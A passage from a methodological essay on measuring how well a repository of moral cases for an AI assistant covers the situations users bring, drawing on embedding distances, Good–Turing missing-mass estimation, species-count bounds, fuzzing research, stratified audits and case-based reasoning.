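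The last step relies on the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, but cosine distance does not obey it. For vectors at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, neighbouring vectors are 0.5 apart, but the first and third are 1.5 apart. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, points out that √(2(1 − cos)), the straight-line distance between vectors of length one, does obey it. Both distances rank pairs in the same order, so the greedy method picks the same situations with either. But cosine distance is proportional to the square of straight-line distance, so the factor of two becomes a factor of four. If ten ideal additions could bring every situation within a cosine distance of 0.1, ten greedy additions would be guaranteed only to bring every situation within 0.4.

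The guarantee also doesn't show that a small radius is worth having. Equilbey compared greedy k-center selection with random choice and with greedy k-medoids, a method that reduces the average distance instead of the largest. In a test on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, k-center selection chose isolated images to label and left the typical image farther from a labelled one than random choice did. On both sets of real images, k-medoids led to more accurate classifiers than random choice. Images of digits differ greatly from moral situations, but a pool of chatbot messages will also contain oddities, and an editor who tried only to minimize the covering radius might use up the experts' time on nonsensical messages.

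### What could justify a threshold

The editors can report 55%, 80% or 97% coverage with the same cases by changing ε, so they need a reason for the value they choose. Common practice doesn't provide one. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95 in nine programs that compare texts by cosine similarity and act when the result passes a fixed value. These cut-offs correspond to distances from 0.70 to 0.05, a range that includes all three of the editors' thresholds.

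Reference pairs narrow the range of thresholds somewhat. If the editors' model behaved like the one Sauter and Schirmer used, a threshold of 0.05 would exclude many light rewordings of a stored case, and 0.7 would include many unrelated situations. But 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all lie between the typical distances for a rewording and for an unrelated dilemma, so the editors cannot use the reference pairs to choose among them.

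Theory suggests a stricter threshold. Equilbey considers Δ, the smallest distance between any two points with different labels. If the covering radius is below Δ, every point has the same label as its nearest labelled point, because points with different labels are at least Δ apart. For a repository, a threshold below Δ would guarantee that each covered situation has the same correct verdict as its nearest case.

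This guarantee requires many labels. On the smaller of his two sets of digit images, greedy k-center selection had to label 54% of the images before the radius fell below Δ. On the larger set, it had to label between 88% and 93%, depending on how he measured distance. Moral texts may require labeling an even larger share, because one word can reverse an instruction. Frias measured a similarity of 0.96 between "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and a version that began with "Administer". If a repository's situations included such a pair with opposite verdicts, Δ would be at most 0.04, and few of the 100 situations about confidences would lie that close to a stored case.

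The same problem affects the main argument for minimising the covering radius. Sener and Savarese prove that the average error over a pool is at most a constant times the radius, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. Their proof assumes that the model makes no errors on the labelled points and that the probability of each label changes with distance no faster than some fixed rate. For definite verdicts, that rate must be at least 1/Δ. With Δ = 0.04 it is at least 25, so at a distance of 0.3 the theorem would allow the probability of a verdict to change by 7.5. The bound would be true but useless, because a probability can never change by more than 1. Equilbey found that this was usually the case in practice too. With fixed representations of the images, none of the bounds he tested on the two sets of digits ruled anything out.

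Asking people is more practical. Suppose experts give a verdict on each of the 100 new situations, and the editors check how often it matches the verdict on the nearest stored case.

| Distance to nearest case | Situations | Same verdict as the nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 55 | 50 (91%) |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 17 | 9 (53%) |
| Over 0.4 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

If the only verdicts are to disclose or to stay silent, a match rate of 53% is little better than tossing a coin. An editor who wanted at least 90% would set the threshold at 0.2 and report coverage of 55%. Editors should look at each band separately, because the 78% match rate for all 97 situations within 0.4 hides how poor the matches at the far end are. The 90% minimum is a choice, and it should probably depend on how much harm a wrong verdict could do. A threshold found this way applies only to the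 embedding model, the kind of text and the cases that the editors tested.

### Whether near texts are morally alike

Minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ by a small edit, are a demanding test for embeddings because the edit can change the verdict while leaving almost all the words the same. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 moral pairs that differ by 4.2 tokens on average, such as lying to save innocent lives and lying to save one's public face.

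Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, measured how strongly people react to edits of this kind. They took 30 short scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. They had 374 US participants rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" averaged −2.94, and "to shave him" averaged 0.48. Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners averaged 2.60, and changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" lowered the rating to −1.35. The average change across scenarios was 2.20 points. These results show that a very small change in a text can greatly change how people judge it morally, but they don't indicate how often similar texts differ morally in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately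 chose edits that alter the meaning.

The same edits changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings by only 0.42 points on average. Its ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. Ratings from two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of it trained on data from psychology experiments, changed by about 1.2 points, though often on different scenarios from the people's ratings. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Schröder and colleagues collected ratings rather than measuring distances between embeddings, so their results are only indirect evidence about coverage.

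Frias tested embeddings directly, but on software and clinical instructions rather than moral cases. One product he audited was a guard meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction changed in meaning. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, because it reacted only to similarity below 0.60 and the edited versions never scored below 0.83 against the originals. Turning "must" into "should" and changing a quantity were harder to detect than a plain negation. Both kinds of edit can matter in a moral case, for example when the danger to a third party goes from possible to certain.

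Part of the explanation is that people can usually reverse an instruction with a word or two, but restating it faithfully in fresh language replaces most of the words. In his texts, the original and a reversal shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while the original and a full restatement shared about 6%. The embeddings therefore moved less for a reversal than for a restatement in all 180 of his comparisons.

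Frias then corrected for this by writing pairs in which reversals kept as many of the original words as restatements did. Embeddings did much better on these pairs. The two best of nine set-ups gave a restatement a higher similarity than a reversal between 79% and 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The set-up in the audited guard stayed close to chance. So embeddings can contain information about reversals, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. Even for the better models, no single cut-off worked well, because the best value depended on how many words the two texts shared. The test used only 80 pairs, labelled by one person, so the exact figures are uncertain.

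Other work supports the general finding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a sentence about funding had a similarity of 0.98 to its negation, but 0.96 to a version with "very well" added. *Sentence Smith* (2025) edited sentences in several controlled ways to see which edits mislead embedding models. Negation accounted for 29% of the errors, swapping roles for 21%, and replacing a word with a more general one for about 9%. Role swaps matter particularly for moral cases, since a doctor who deceives a patient may deserve a different verdict from a patient who deceives a doctor. *Sentence Smith* also found that many models handled negation moderately well, so the choice of model matters.

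Some small edits to a case leave many people's verdicts unchanged. Sauter and Schirmer took dilemmas in which someone can do good by breaking a moral rule, and altered the context while keeping the possible actions the same. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the gang's leader. Different versions spelled out the benefits of killing him, described the hostages' screams, or made the hostages the reader's own family. They surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The share of choices to break the rule rose by about 8 percentage points when the text stated the benefits, 11 when it described suffering, and 12 when it involved someone close to the reader. For many people, then, a precedent about strangers would still lead to the right answer about family. But the edit with the largest effect is also among the shortest. It can be made by replacing "a group of hostages"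 with "your family", whereas stating the benefits took an extra clause.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six simple classifiers on the internal vectors of small language models. Each classifier learned to separate sentences about one kind of moral concern, such as harm or loyalty, from neutral sentences on the same topic, which gave six directions in the vector space. The average cosine between pairs of these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matching set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions were distinct but related.

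That is encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a repository contains cases about loyalty. It is less helpful for telling verdicts apart, because the classifiers separate moral text from neutral text, not right from wrong. Keeping a friend's secret and betraying it are both about loyalty, so they could score equally high. Reblitz-Richardson used only 32 training pairs for each direction and models with at most about seven billion parameters, so larger models might represent more.

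*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found a similar split for single words. In Pythia, a family of language models, cosine similarity separated synonyms from antonyms slightly at the first layer and not at all in later ones, though other parts of the model's activity did contain the relation. This suggests that the problem may come less from the vectors than from weighting all their entries equally. It also illustrates the philosopher Nelson Goodman's complaint that similarity means little until someone specifies in what respect.

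### How many cases it takes to fill the space

Even if nearby texts were morally alike, a repository might still need an impossible number of cases. If each case covers a ball of radius ε in a space of D dimensions, the ball's volume is proportional to ε to the power D. Halving the radius therefore requires about 4 times as many balls in two dimensions, 8 times as many in three, and 2 to the power D times as many in general.

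Reducing the threshold for confidences from a cosine distance of 0.4 to 0.2 shrinks the straight-line radius from 0.89 to 0.63. If situations fill D dimensions, this multiplies the number of cases needed by 2 to the power D/2. The guard that Frias audited uses vectors with 256 entries. If situations filled all 256 dimensions, the lower threshold would require about 3 × 10³⁸ times as many cases. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) has a related result for points spread over a high-dimensional sphere. Unless the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension, at least one will almost certainly have its nearest neighbour about √2 times the sphere's radius away. Two vectors that far apart are roughly at right angles, with a cosine distance of about 1.

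The usual reply is that real texts occupy only a small part of the space. Most lists of 256 numbers correspond to nothing that anyone would write, and questions about confidences are a small part of what people do write. The number of cases needed then depends on how many directions such texts actually vary in. If 40 cases were just enough at a threshold of 0.4, the lower threshold would take about 1,280 cases in 10 dimensions and about 41,000 in 20. A well-funded project could collect 1,280 cases but probably not 41,000.

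When the number of randomly chosen cases doubles, the typical straight-line distance to the nearest one should fall by about 7% in 10 dimensions but only 0.3% in 256. Editors could check this by comparing a random 20 of their cases with all 40, though they would need to repeat the draw many times to detect a difference as small as 0.3%.

Even if the reply is right that the space has few dimensions, which would make it easier to fill, those dimensions may not capture moral differences. Texts about confidences presumably vary most in topic, length and style. If adding a broken promise to a text barely changes its vector, a few hundred cases could lie close to texts on every topic and still contain no broken promises.

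### Possible repairs

The easiest repair is to use a better embedding model. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the standard definition of similarity in this field depends mainly on topic and ignores negation, and it proposes an adapter to make existing models more sensitive to negation. Frias tried simpler fixes. He replaced the guard's embedding model with the one that had done best in his audit, but the guard did no better than chance. He also tuned a rule on his balanced pairs that took shared wording into account. It got 75% right on one set of rewritten instructions, but only 53% on a second set from a separate writing session (averaging over faithful and altered rewrites). Any repair to a coverage measure should therefore be tested on texts by other writers before anyone relies on it.

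Another approach extracts the morally relevant content first and embeds only that. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, did this with 300 scenarios about six actions, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. A language model reduced each scenario to a short phrase naming its main action, and the researchers embedded these phrases and grouped them by distance. With the best prompts, the groups matched the six intended actions with a score of up to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce.

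People may approve of a killing in one context and condemn it in another, so knowing the action is not enough to predict their judgment. Morlat and colleagues therefore collected judgments from 101 people, who could blame, support or stay neutral, and grouped scenarios with the same action by how the judgments were distributed. A language model then listed features of each group, and the system learned how much weight to give each feature. Its predictions matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, while the same language models matched it about 30% of the time when asked directly.

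The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the 30% baseline is weak. Random guessing among three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, and one of the models reached 64% by itself with its best prompt. Extraction can also introduce errors. In an example from the paper, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. The extracted features include an armed attacker, although the scenario as printed mentions no weapon.

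For confidences, extraction would bring together texts that differ only on the surface, such as the heart medication case and the one about the drive across a desert. But a person or a language model has to decide which features to extract, and that list could again leave out age or the chance of a compromise. A reviewer could at least see the extracted features and notice what was missing.

The more ambitious repair is to learn the distance from human verdicts. A program would look for a matrix W that makes the distance |Wx − Wy| small for situations that people judge alike and large for those they judge differently, rather than weighting every entry of the vector equally. Evidence that particular parts of a model's activity represent relations between words suggests that such a matrix can be found, but learning it would take many verdicts. In Equilbey's experiments with digit images, learned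 distances were no clear improvement for randomly chosen labels until the network had been trained on at least 1,000 labelled images. Moral verdicts may require more, since people disagree about them more often than they disagree about digits.

The program also should not learn from verdicts alone. If the only verdicts are to disclose or to stay silent, it could follow its instructions perfectly by moving every situation to one of two points. Two cases would then cover everything, but they would not help a user tell which point a new situation belongs to. It would be better to ask the experts whether a particular stored case is a good precedent for a particular new situation, and why. Even then, the program could learn only from differences that occur in its examples. If every confider in the examples were an adult, the program would not learn to give age any weight, and a ten-year-old's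 secret could appear right next to an adult's and count as covered.

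## Coverage as the chance that the next situation is already represented

The confidences grid gives every cell the same weight, although users may ask about some combinations every day and others once in ten years. On the statistical view, coverage depends on how often each kind of situation arises. The missing mass is the chance that the next situation is of a kind the repository lacks, and coverage is 1 minus that. If five kinds make up 98% of the situations users bring, a repository with one case of each has 98% coverage, even if a thousand other kinds exist.

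The editors only need to recognise when two situations are of the same kind. They don't have to list the kinds in advance, so the estimate can allow for kinds that nobody has thought of yet. The kinds that have arrived only once provide a good deal of information about those that have never arrived.

### Estimating the missing mass

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published the standard method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had worked it out while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. If n situations arrive at random and f₁ kinds appear exactly once among them, the Good–Turing estimate is

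missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Each of the n situations would have been new to an editor who had seen only the other n − 1 if none of those were of its kind. This is true of exactly the f₁ situations whose kind appears once, so f₁/n is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a further situation will be new.

The algebra is short. If kind i has probability pᵢ, it is absent from n draws and then turns up in the next one with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. It appears exactly once in n draws with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding over all kinds gives

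expected missing mass after n draws = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

expected f₁ / n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent, so the average value of f₁/n equals the average missing mass after n − 1 draws, which is slightly more than the average missing mass after n. This holds however many kinds there are and however common each one is.

Suppose the 40 cases about confidences were random draws from what users bring. Six of the 12 filled cells hold one case each, three hold two each, and the other three hold 28 in total. The missing mass is then 6/40, or 15%, and coverage is 85%. Coverage is higher than the 67% share of cells that are filled because the situations in the empty cells seem to be rarer. If the six empty cells share 15% of situations, each accounts for 2.5% on average, compared with about 7% for a filled cell.

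Lee and Böhme worked out the bias exactly in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024). The correction is to subtract f₂ (the number of kinds seen twice) divided by the number of possible pairs of draws, add f₃ divided by the number of possible triples, and so on. For the confidences, the first correction is 3/780, which lowers the estimate from 15% to 14.6%.

Chance matters far more than this bias. *STADS* (Böhme 2018), which applies these methods to software testing, cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1/n for n draws. With 40 draws, the typical error could be as large as 16 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. With 1,000 draws, it would be at most about 3 points. Lee and Böhme also searched for better estimators with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves candidate formulas by repeatedly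 altering them and keeping the best. The estimators it found had a mean squared error about 20% lower than Good–Turing's. That would reduce an error of 16 points to 14, so an editor with 40 cases would gain more by collecting more cases than by switching estimators.

### Why the number of missing kinds is harder to estimate

An editor might also want to know how many kinds the repository lacks. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the total from S, the number of kinds seen, and the numbers seen once and twice:

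number of kinds ≥ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

For the confidences, this gives 12 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 18. If many kinds have appeared once and few have appeared twice, most of them must be so rare that others have probably gone unseen. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice. The two sides are equal, apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n, when all kinds are equally common. Otherwise the true number of kinds tends to be higher than the bound. The grid has only 18 cells, so here the bound equals the largest possible number, but there is no such maximum when the editors define kinds as they go along.

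*Estimating the Number of Species* (Bunge and Fitzpatrick, 1993) reviews more than 120 publications on this problem. Historians face it when they estimate how many dies a mint used for an ancient coin, and linguists when they estimate the size of an author's vocabulary. Bunge and Fitzpatrick concluded that the problem resists statistical solution, because a large number of very rare kinds may remain unseen no matter how many have been found. Without assumptions about how common the kinds are, no unbiased estimator exists, and the bias of any estimator can be arbitrarily large. Good himself told them he did not think it was usually possible to get more than an approximate lower bound on the number of kinds.

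Suppose the grid leaves out a thousand kinds of confidence, each of which arises once in a million situations. Forty draws would contain none of them about 96% of the time, so the editors would usually see the same data whether there were 18 kinds or 1,018. But the missing mass would differ by only 0.1 percentage points. This is why estimates of coverage are more reliable than estimates of the number of kinds, as Bunge and Fitzpatrick found. That is a good reason to report the missing mass, although 0.1% of situations may still matter if some of them involve a threat to kill somebody.

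### What a larger sample would add

Editors who are deciding whether to collect more cases need a forecast. In 1956 Good and Toulmin, in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, showed how to make one from the sample already in hand. If a random sample grows to λ times its size, the number of new kinds to expect is approximately

(λ − 1)f₁ − (λ − 1)²f₂ + (λ − 1)³f₃ − …

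When the sample doubles, λ − 1 is 1 and the series reduces to f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − …. For the confidences, the cells with one or two cases contribute 6 − 3 = 3 new kinds. Each of the three crowded cells then adds 1 if its number of cases is odd and subtracts 1 if it is even. Since those numbers add up to 28, either two of them are odd and the estimate is 4, or none is and the estimate is 0. Which of these happens is a matter of chance, unrelated to rare kinds. Good and Toulmin recommend smoothing the counts first, which largely removes this effect.

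Forecasts beyond doubling are much less reliable, because the powers of λ − 1 magnify chance variation in the counts. With five times as many cases, the first two terms give 24 − 48, an impossible −24 new kinds. Good and Toulmin used a summation technique of Euler's to get sensible answers for samples up to about five times the original size, but they could not find a useful limit on the error it introduces. An editor with 40 random cases therefore has some basis for forecasting how many new kinds the next 40 will contain, but not much for forecasting the next 400.

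One of their examples shows that a sample can have high coverage while missing many kinds. A light trap caught 15,609 moths of 240 species, 35 of which appeared only once. The missing mass was about 0.2%, so coverage was about 99.8%, yet they expected about 22 more species if the sample doubled. Similarly, a repository could represent nearly every situation that users bring and still lack dozens of kinds.

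Good and Toulmin also tested their method on words from Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*. They took 1,000 words from the ends of lines on selected pages and found 528 different ones, of which 404 appeared once. From this they predicted 1,678 different words in a sample of 5,000, but there were 1,832. They thought the sample was not random enough. An uncommon word tends to recur on the page where its topic comes up, so it is less likely to appear exactly once than in a random sample. This clustering makes f₁ too small and the coverage estimate too high.

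Moral cases cluster too. A user may describe the same quarrel in five messages, and the University of Washington process creates clusters on purpose. If GPT-4 writes three versions of every seed case, and the editors count versions of one seed as the same kind, no kind appears only once. The estimated missing mass is then zero and the estimated coverage is 100%, whatever the seeds leave out. Counting each seed or each user as a single draw avoids this. If editors instead choose cases to be as different as possible, for instance by greedy k-center selection, most kinds appear only once and the formula underestimates coverage.

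### Experience in software testing

In his article, Böhme applies these estimators on a large scale to fuzzers, which are programs that look for errors in other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. He treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the software as its species. He ran a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images.

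| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The tester can decide in advance what chance of a new path is acceptable and stop when the estimate falls below it. Feng and colleagues had no such stopping rule. If situations arrived at random, the makers of a repository could keep adding cases until the missing mass was below, say, 2%.

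Böhme also shows that when testing has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. Any input that would cause an error must then produce a combination of path and outcome not yet seen, so an error cannot be more likely than an unseen combination. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) likewise treats the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound in this case. The same reasoning works for a repository if experts have checked a random sample of situations and found no bad answers. It fails if the experts cannot recognise a bad answer, just as the guarantee for software covers only errors that the testing tool can detect.

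The figures also show that a bound can be wrong in practice. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, an estimated 77.6% of the total, which implies a total of about 6,370. Six and a half days later it had found only 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. So the earlier total, which should have been a lower bound, was probably about 1,000 paths too high. Forecasts can also be too low. Ten minutes into the test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the statements in the code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

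Böhme attributes that jump to the fuzzer's adaptive strategy. When an input finds something new, the fuzzer keeps it and generates others like it, so the chance of finding a particular error increases as testing goes on. The estimators assume that the probabilities stay the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) developed estimators for this problem in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research on adaptive fuzzers that found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk.

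Anyone who extends a repository by following up on troublesome cases is sampling adaptively too. The population of situations can also change without any action by the editors. If the developer gives the assistant access to a family's shared calendar, a kind of secret that never came up before may come up every day. A missing mass of 2% measured in March is then an unreliable estimate for June, and the editors can find out what has changed only by drawing a new sample.

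### What counts as one kind

The formulas use counts of kinds but don't define a kind. The results for the 40 cases vary greatly with the definition.

| What counts as a kind | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Coverage | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the information | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | not defined |
| A cell of the grid | 12 | 6 | 3 | 85% | 18 |
| Each case separately, except for one matching pair | 39 | 38 | 1 | 5% | 761 |
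| Each case separately | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% | not defined |

If every case is its own kind, all 40 kinds appear once and the missing mass is 40/40. Coverage is zero and would stay zero even if the editors collected a million cases. This result is correct, because if no situation ever resembles another in a relevant way, the next one will certainly be new. The bound on the number of kinds is very sensitive to a single match. It is undefined when no two cases are alike, but it becomes 761 if one pair counts as alike.

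Very broad kinds are no better. Sorting cases only by who asks gives 100% coverage, but a case about a brother who wants to know about a surprise party then represents a situation in which a brother wants to find a sister in hiding. A useful definition has to be broad enough for kinds to recur, and narrow enough that a case is a good guide to other situations of its kind. Experts' judgments about which cases are good precedents for which situations could set the boundaries too. If experts accept very few pairings of case and situation, the sample has to be much larger before the estimate is informative. The editors should settle on a definition before counting and have two people sort the cases independently, since a disagreement about a handful of rare cases can change f₁ by half.

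### Which population to draw from

The most serious difficulty for this view of coverage is the choice of sampling frame, the source from which the random sample is drawn. Böhme warns that his estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. He compares this with ecology, where a net may not hold animals smaller than its mesh and a light trap may not attract species that ignore light. More trapping will not reveal the species that ignore light, and the missing mass does not include them either, because the next animal in the trap will never be one of them.

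Online forums are the easiest source of moral situations. People post there when they want strangers to judge a dispute, so puzzling quarrels and grievances are probably over-represented. People who could lose their jobs if a secret came out may never post about it, and people who see nothing wrong with what they did may not post either. Researchers have compared Reddit dilemmas with those of a representative US sample, but the Washington group took many of its seed cases from r/legaladvice, where people bring problems they already regard as legal. A repository might cover 95% of such posts and far less of what people would tell an assistant in private.

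Diary sampling captures situations that nobody would think of posting. Hofmann and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in Everyday Life*, messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days, asking whether they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. The researchers chose the times, so participants could not select only their most interesting stories, although they could still leave out embarrassing ones. The method is weak at capturing rare events. Even if everyone had answered every message, the study would have covered only 18,780 hours. A dilemma faced once in 100,000 waking hours, or about every 17 years, would have appeared 0.2 times on average. Diaries also describe people's own lives, which seldom involve an AI assistant's promise of secrecy.

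If the repository serves a particular assistant, that assistant's deployment logs are the natural sampling frame, because they record what users bring to it. But the logs are incomplete. Users who got a poor answer about an abusive partner may not ask again, so the logs can lack the situations the assistant handles worst. Children may be using an adult's account, which hides their age. The developer also has to find the moral situations among millions of requests for recipes and computer code, and many users won't mention a moral question. For example, a filter that searches for words like "wrong" or "should" could miss a request to summarise a colleague's private messages. Privacy rules may also prevent the developer from reading the most sensitive conversations.

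Curated cases, which editors select because they are instructive or troubling, have no sampling frame in the usual sense. The editors may have chosen a rare case and ignored a thousand common ones. The ratio f₁/n therefore reflects the editors' habits more than the chance that the next situation will be new. Most existing repositories are at least partly curated this way.

### The audit of AI ethics case repositories

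Knight, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Learning about AI ethics from cases*, examined what such collections contain. Most entries report harm caused by AI systems without giving a verdict on what should have been done, so these are not moral case repositories in the full sense, but they do show how a sampling frame affects what a collection omits. The researchers found 25 repositories through their own knowledge, existing lists, links and a web search. They compared the structure of the records in 14 and looked at the cases in eight, which held about 2,000 in total. Under the repositories' own labels, 111 of these cases were about education, with the share ranging from under 1% in the AI Incident Database to 32% in Fairlac, a Latin American collection. After removing cases that were not really about education, the researchers sorted 100 by topic.

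Only three of the 100 cases concerned specialised teaching uses, such as software that adapts to each learner. Another 13 concerned administration, 76 concerned outcomes, such as admissions, or indirect measures of learning, such as scores for teachers, and the remaining eight concerned wider social issues. The researchers found no examples of schools that had considered a tool and decided against it. None of the 14 repositories recorded how different people saw an incident or where ethical principles conflicted, and four had no fields for ethical issues or effects.

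They then read the seven cases about automated teacher evaluation more closely and checked them against seven groups of principles they considered relevant. Six of the cases dealt with transparency, but only one dealt with privacy, and none dealt with all seven groups. A collection may therefore contain plenty of cases about a kind of situation, such as teacher evaluation, and still leave out part of what matters in it, which is a different gap from having no cases of that kind.

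Knight and colleagues did not estimate the missing mass, but it can be estimated from their counts. The 100 cases fall under 26 topics, of which eight have one case and seven have two. That gives a missing mass of 8% and a lower bound of about 31 topics. The remaining 92% is at best an estimate of the chance that the next case added to these repositories will fall under a topic they already include, and it may be too high even for that if some incidents appear in more than one repository. It is hard to accept as the coverage of educational situations in general, because the cases include almost nothing about teaching. That gap presumably comes from the source of the cases. The repositories link most often to news reports, and as Knight and colleagues point out, only some concerns about AI are newsworthy. A firing based on a secret algorithm is news, while a maths program that slowly discourages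 weaker pupils usually isn't. The people who run the repositories then choose among the reports that do appear.

The researchers found the gaps by comparing the cases with what they knew about education, not by analyzing the counts. Their search was not exhaustive, and other experts might have listed other principles. But such expertise is necessary, because no one can tell from a sample alone what its sampling frame excludes.

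### A stratified audit

The Good–Turing estimate is valid only if the repository is a random sample, and few repositories are. Editors can instead draw a fresh random sample of situations and check how many the repository represents. This method works however they chose the cases in the repository.

A plain random sample would consist mostly of ordinary situations. The editors can correct for this by dividing situations into strata (subgroups that they sample separately) and taking more of the grave ones than their share of traffic would justify. For the confidences repository, the audit could go as follows:

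1. Define the frame, for example every conversation in the past three months in which someone asked the assistant for information that another person had confided.
2. Write a rule that separates grave situations from ordinary ones, such as whether silence or disclosure could lead to serious injury, and apply it before anyone looks at the repository.
3. Estimate what share of the traffic each stratum makes up.
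4. Draw 200 situations at random from each stratum, with no more than one from any user.
5. Have two reviewers decide independently whether the repository contains a case of the same kind, under a definition of "kind" that they cannot change during the audit.
6. Calculate the gap rate in each stratum, with a margin of error.
7. Add cases to fill the gaps, then draw new situations for the next audit, because the repository now covers the old ones by design.

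Sorting situations by stakes in the second step needs particular care. The brother who asks whether his sister is well seems to be making small talk unless the reader knows that she has stopped taking her heart medication. If the sorting rule misses such conversations, they stay in the ordinary stratum, which the audit samples thinly. Reviewers can look for them by reading a few hundred conversations from that stratum in full.

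When the reviewers find no gaps, the result limits how common gaps can be, though some may still exist. If the true gap rate is p, the chance of seeing no gaps in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 200 draws and no gaps, the editors can say with 95% confidence that the gap rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 draws with no gaps.

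The rule also shows why the strata matter. If 10% of situations are grave, a plain random sample of 400 would include only about 40 grave ones. Even if the repository covered all 40, the gap rate for grave situations could still be as high as 7.5%. The stratified audit lowers that limit to 1.5% with the same total number of reviews.

### Weighting by stakes

Suppose the audit finds gaps in 10 of the 200 ordinary situations and 80 of the 200 grave ones, which are rates of 5% and 40%. Ordinary situations make up 90% of traffic. The chance that the next situation falls in a gap is then

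0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

If the editors give the two strata equal weight instead, the result is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

Both calculations are valid. A developer can use the 8.5% to see how often the assistant will have to manage without a suitable case. It is a poor guide to harm, because a repository can achieve a low figure by covering surprise parties well even if it covers suicide threats badly. The difference between the two results is too large to be due to chance. With these samples, the margins of error are about 3 percentage points for the traffic-weighted figure and 4 for the equally weighted one.

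Equal weights imply a view about harm, even though they may look neutral. Grave situations are one-ninth as common as ordinary ones here, so equal weights treat a gap in a grave situation as nine times as bad as a gap in an ordinary one. Weighting by traffic treats the two as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. An editor who thought a grave gap was 20 times as bad would multiply the grave share of traffic by 20, leave the ordinary share unchanged, and get a weighted gap rate of 29%. The right multiple is a moral judgment, and people who agree about every case in the repository may disagree about it.

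An organisation that wanted to look good could therefore choose its weights to report anything between 5% and 40% from the same audit. Publishing the gap rate and traffic share for each stratum would prevent this by letting readers apply their own weights. It would also help the editors set priorities. On the traffic-weighted measure, halving the gap rate for grave situations lowers the total by 2 percentage points, while halving it for ordinary situations lowers it by 2.25, so the editors would have a slight reason to work on the ordinary ones first. If they count a grave gap as even twice as bad as an ordinary one, they would have reason to start with the grave situations instead.

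## Coverage as the share of situations the stored cases can decide

Even when an audit finds that a repository has a case of the same kind as a new situation, that case may not settle the situation. Researchers in case-based reasoning measure whether stored cases can solve new problems. They say that a stored case covers the problems the system can solve by adapting that case, and they define competence as the share of all problems that the system solves correctly.

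### What a single case contributes

*Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) defines the coverage set of a case as every problem the case can solve, and the reachability set of a problem as every case that can solve it. Suppose the experts behind the confidences repository agree on which of four stored cases could decide which of the others.

| Stored case | Cases it can decide | Cases that can decide it |
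|---|---|---|
| Heart medication, brother asks | itself, insulin, desert drive | itself |
| Insulin, sister asks | itself | itself, heart medication |
| Desert drive, mother asks | itself | itself, heart medication |
| Surprise party, brother asks | itself | itself |

The heart medication and surprise party cases are pivotal because no other case can decide them, so deleting either would leave a gap. The insulin and desert cases are auxiliary because another case can decide everything they can and more. Smyth and Keane also describe two intermediate types. Support cases come in groups with the same coverage, so a repository needs only one from each group. A spanning case links regions that other cases already cover, and is needed only if some of those cases are deleted.

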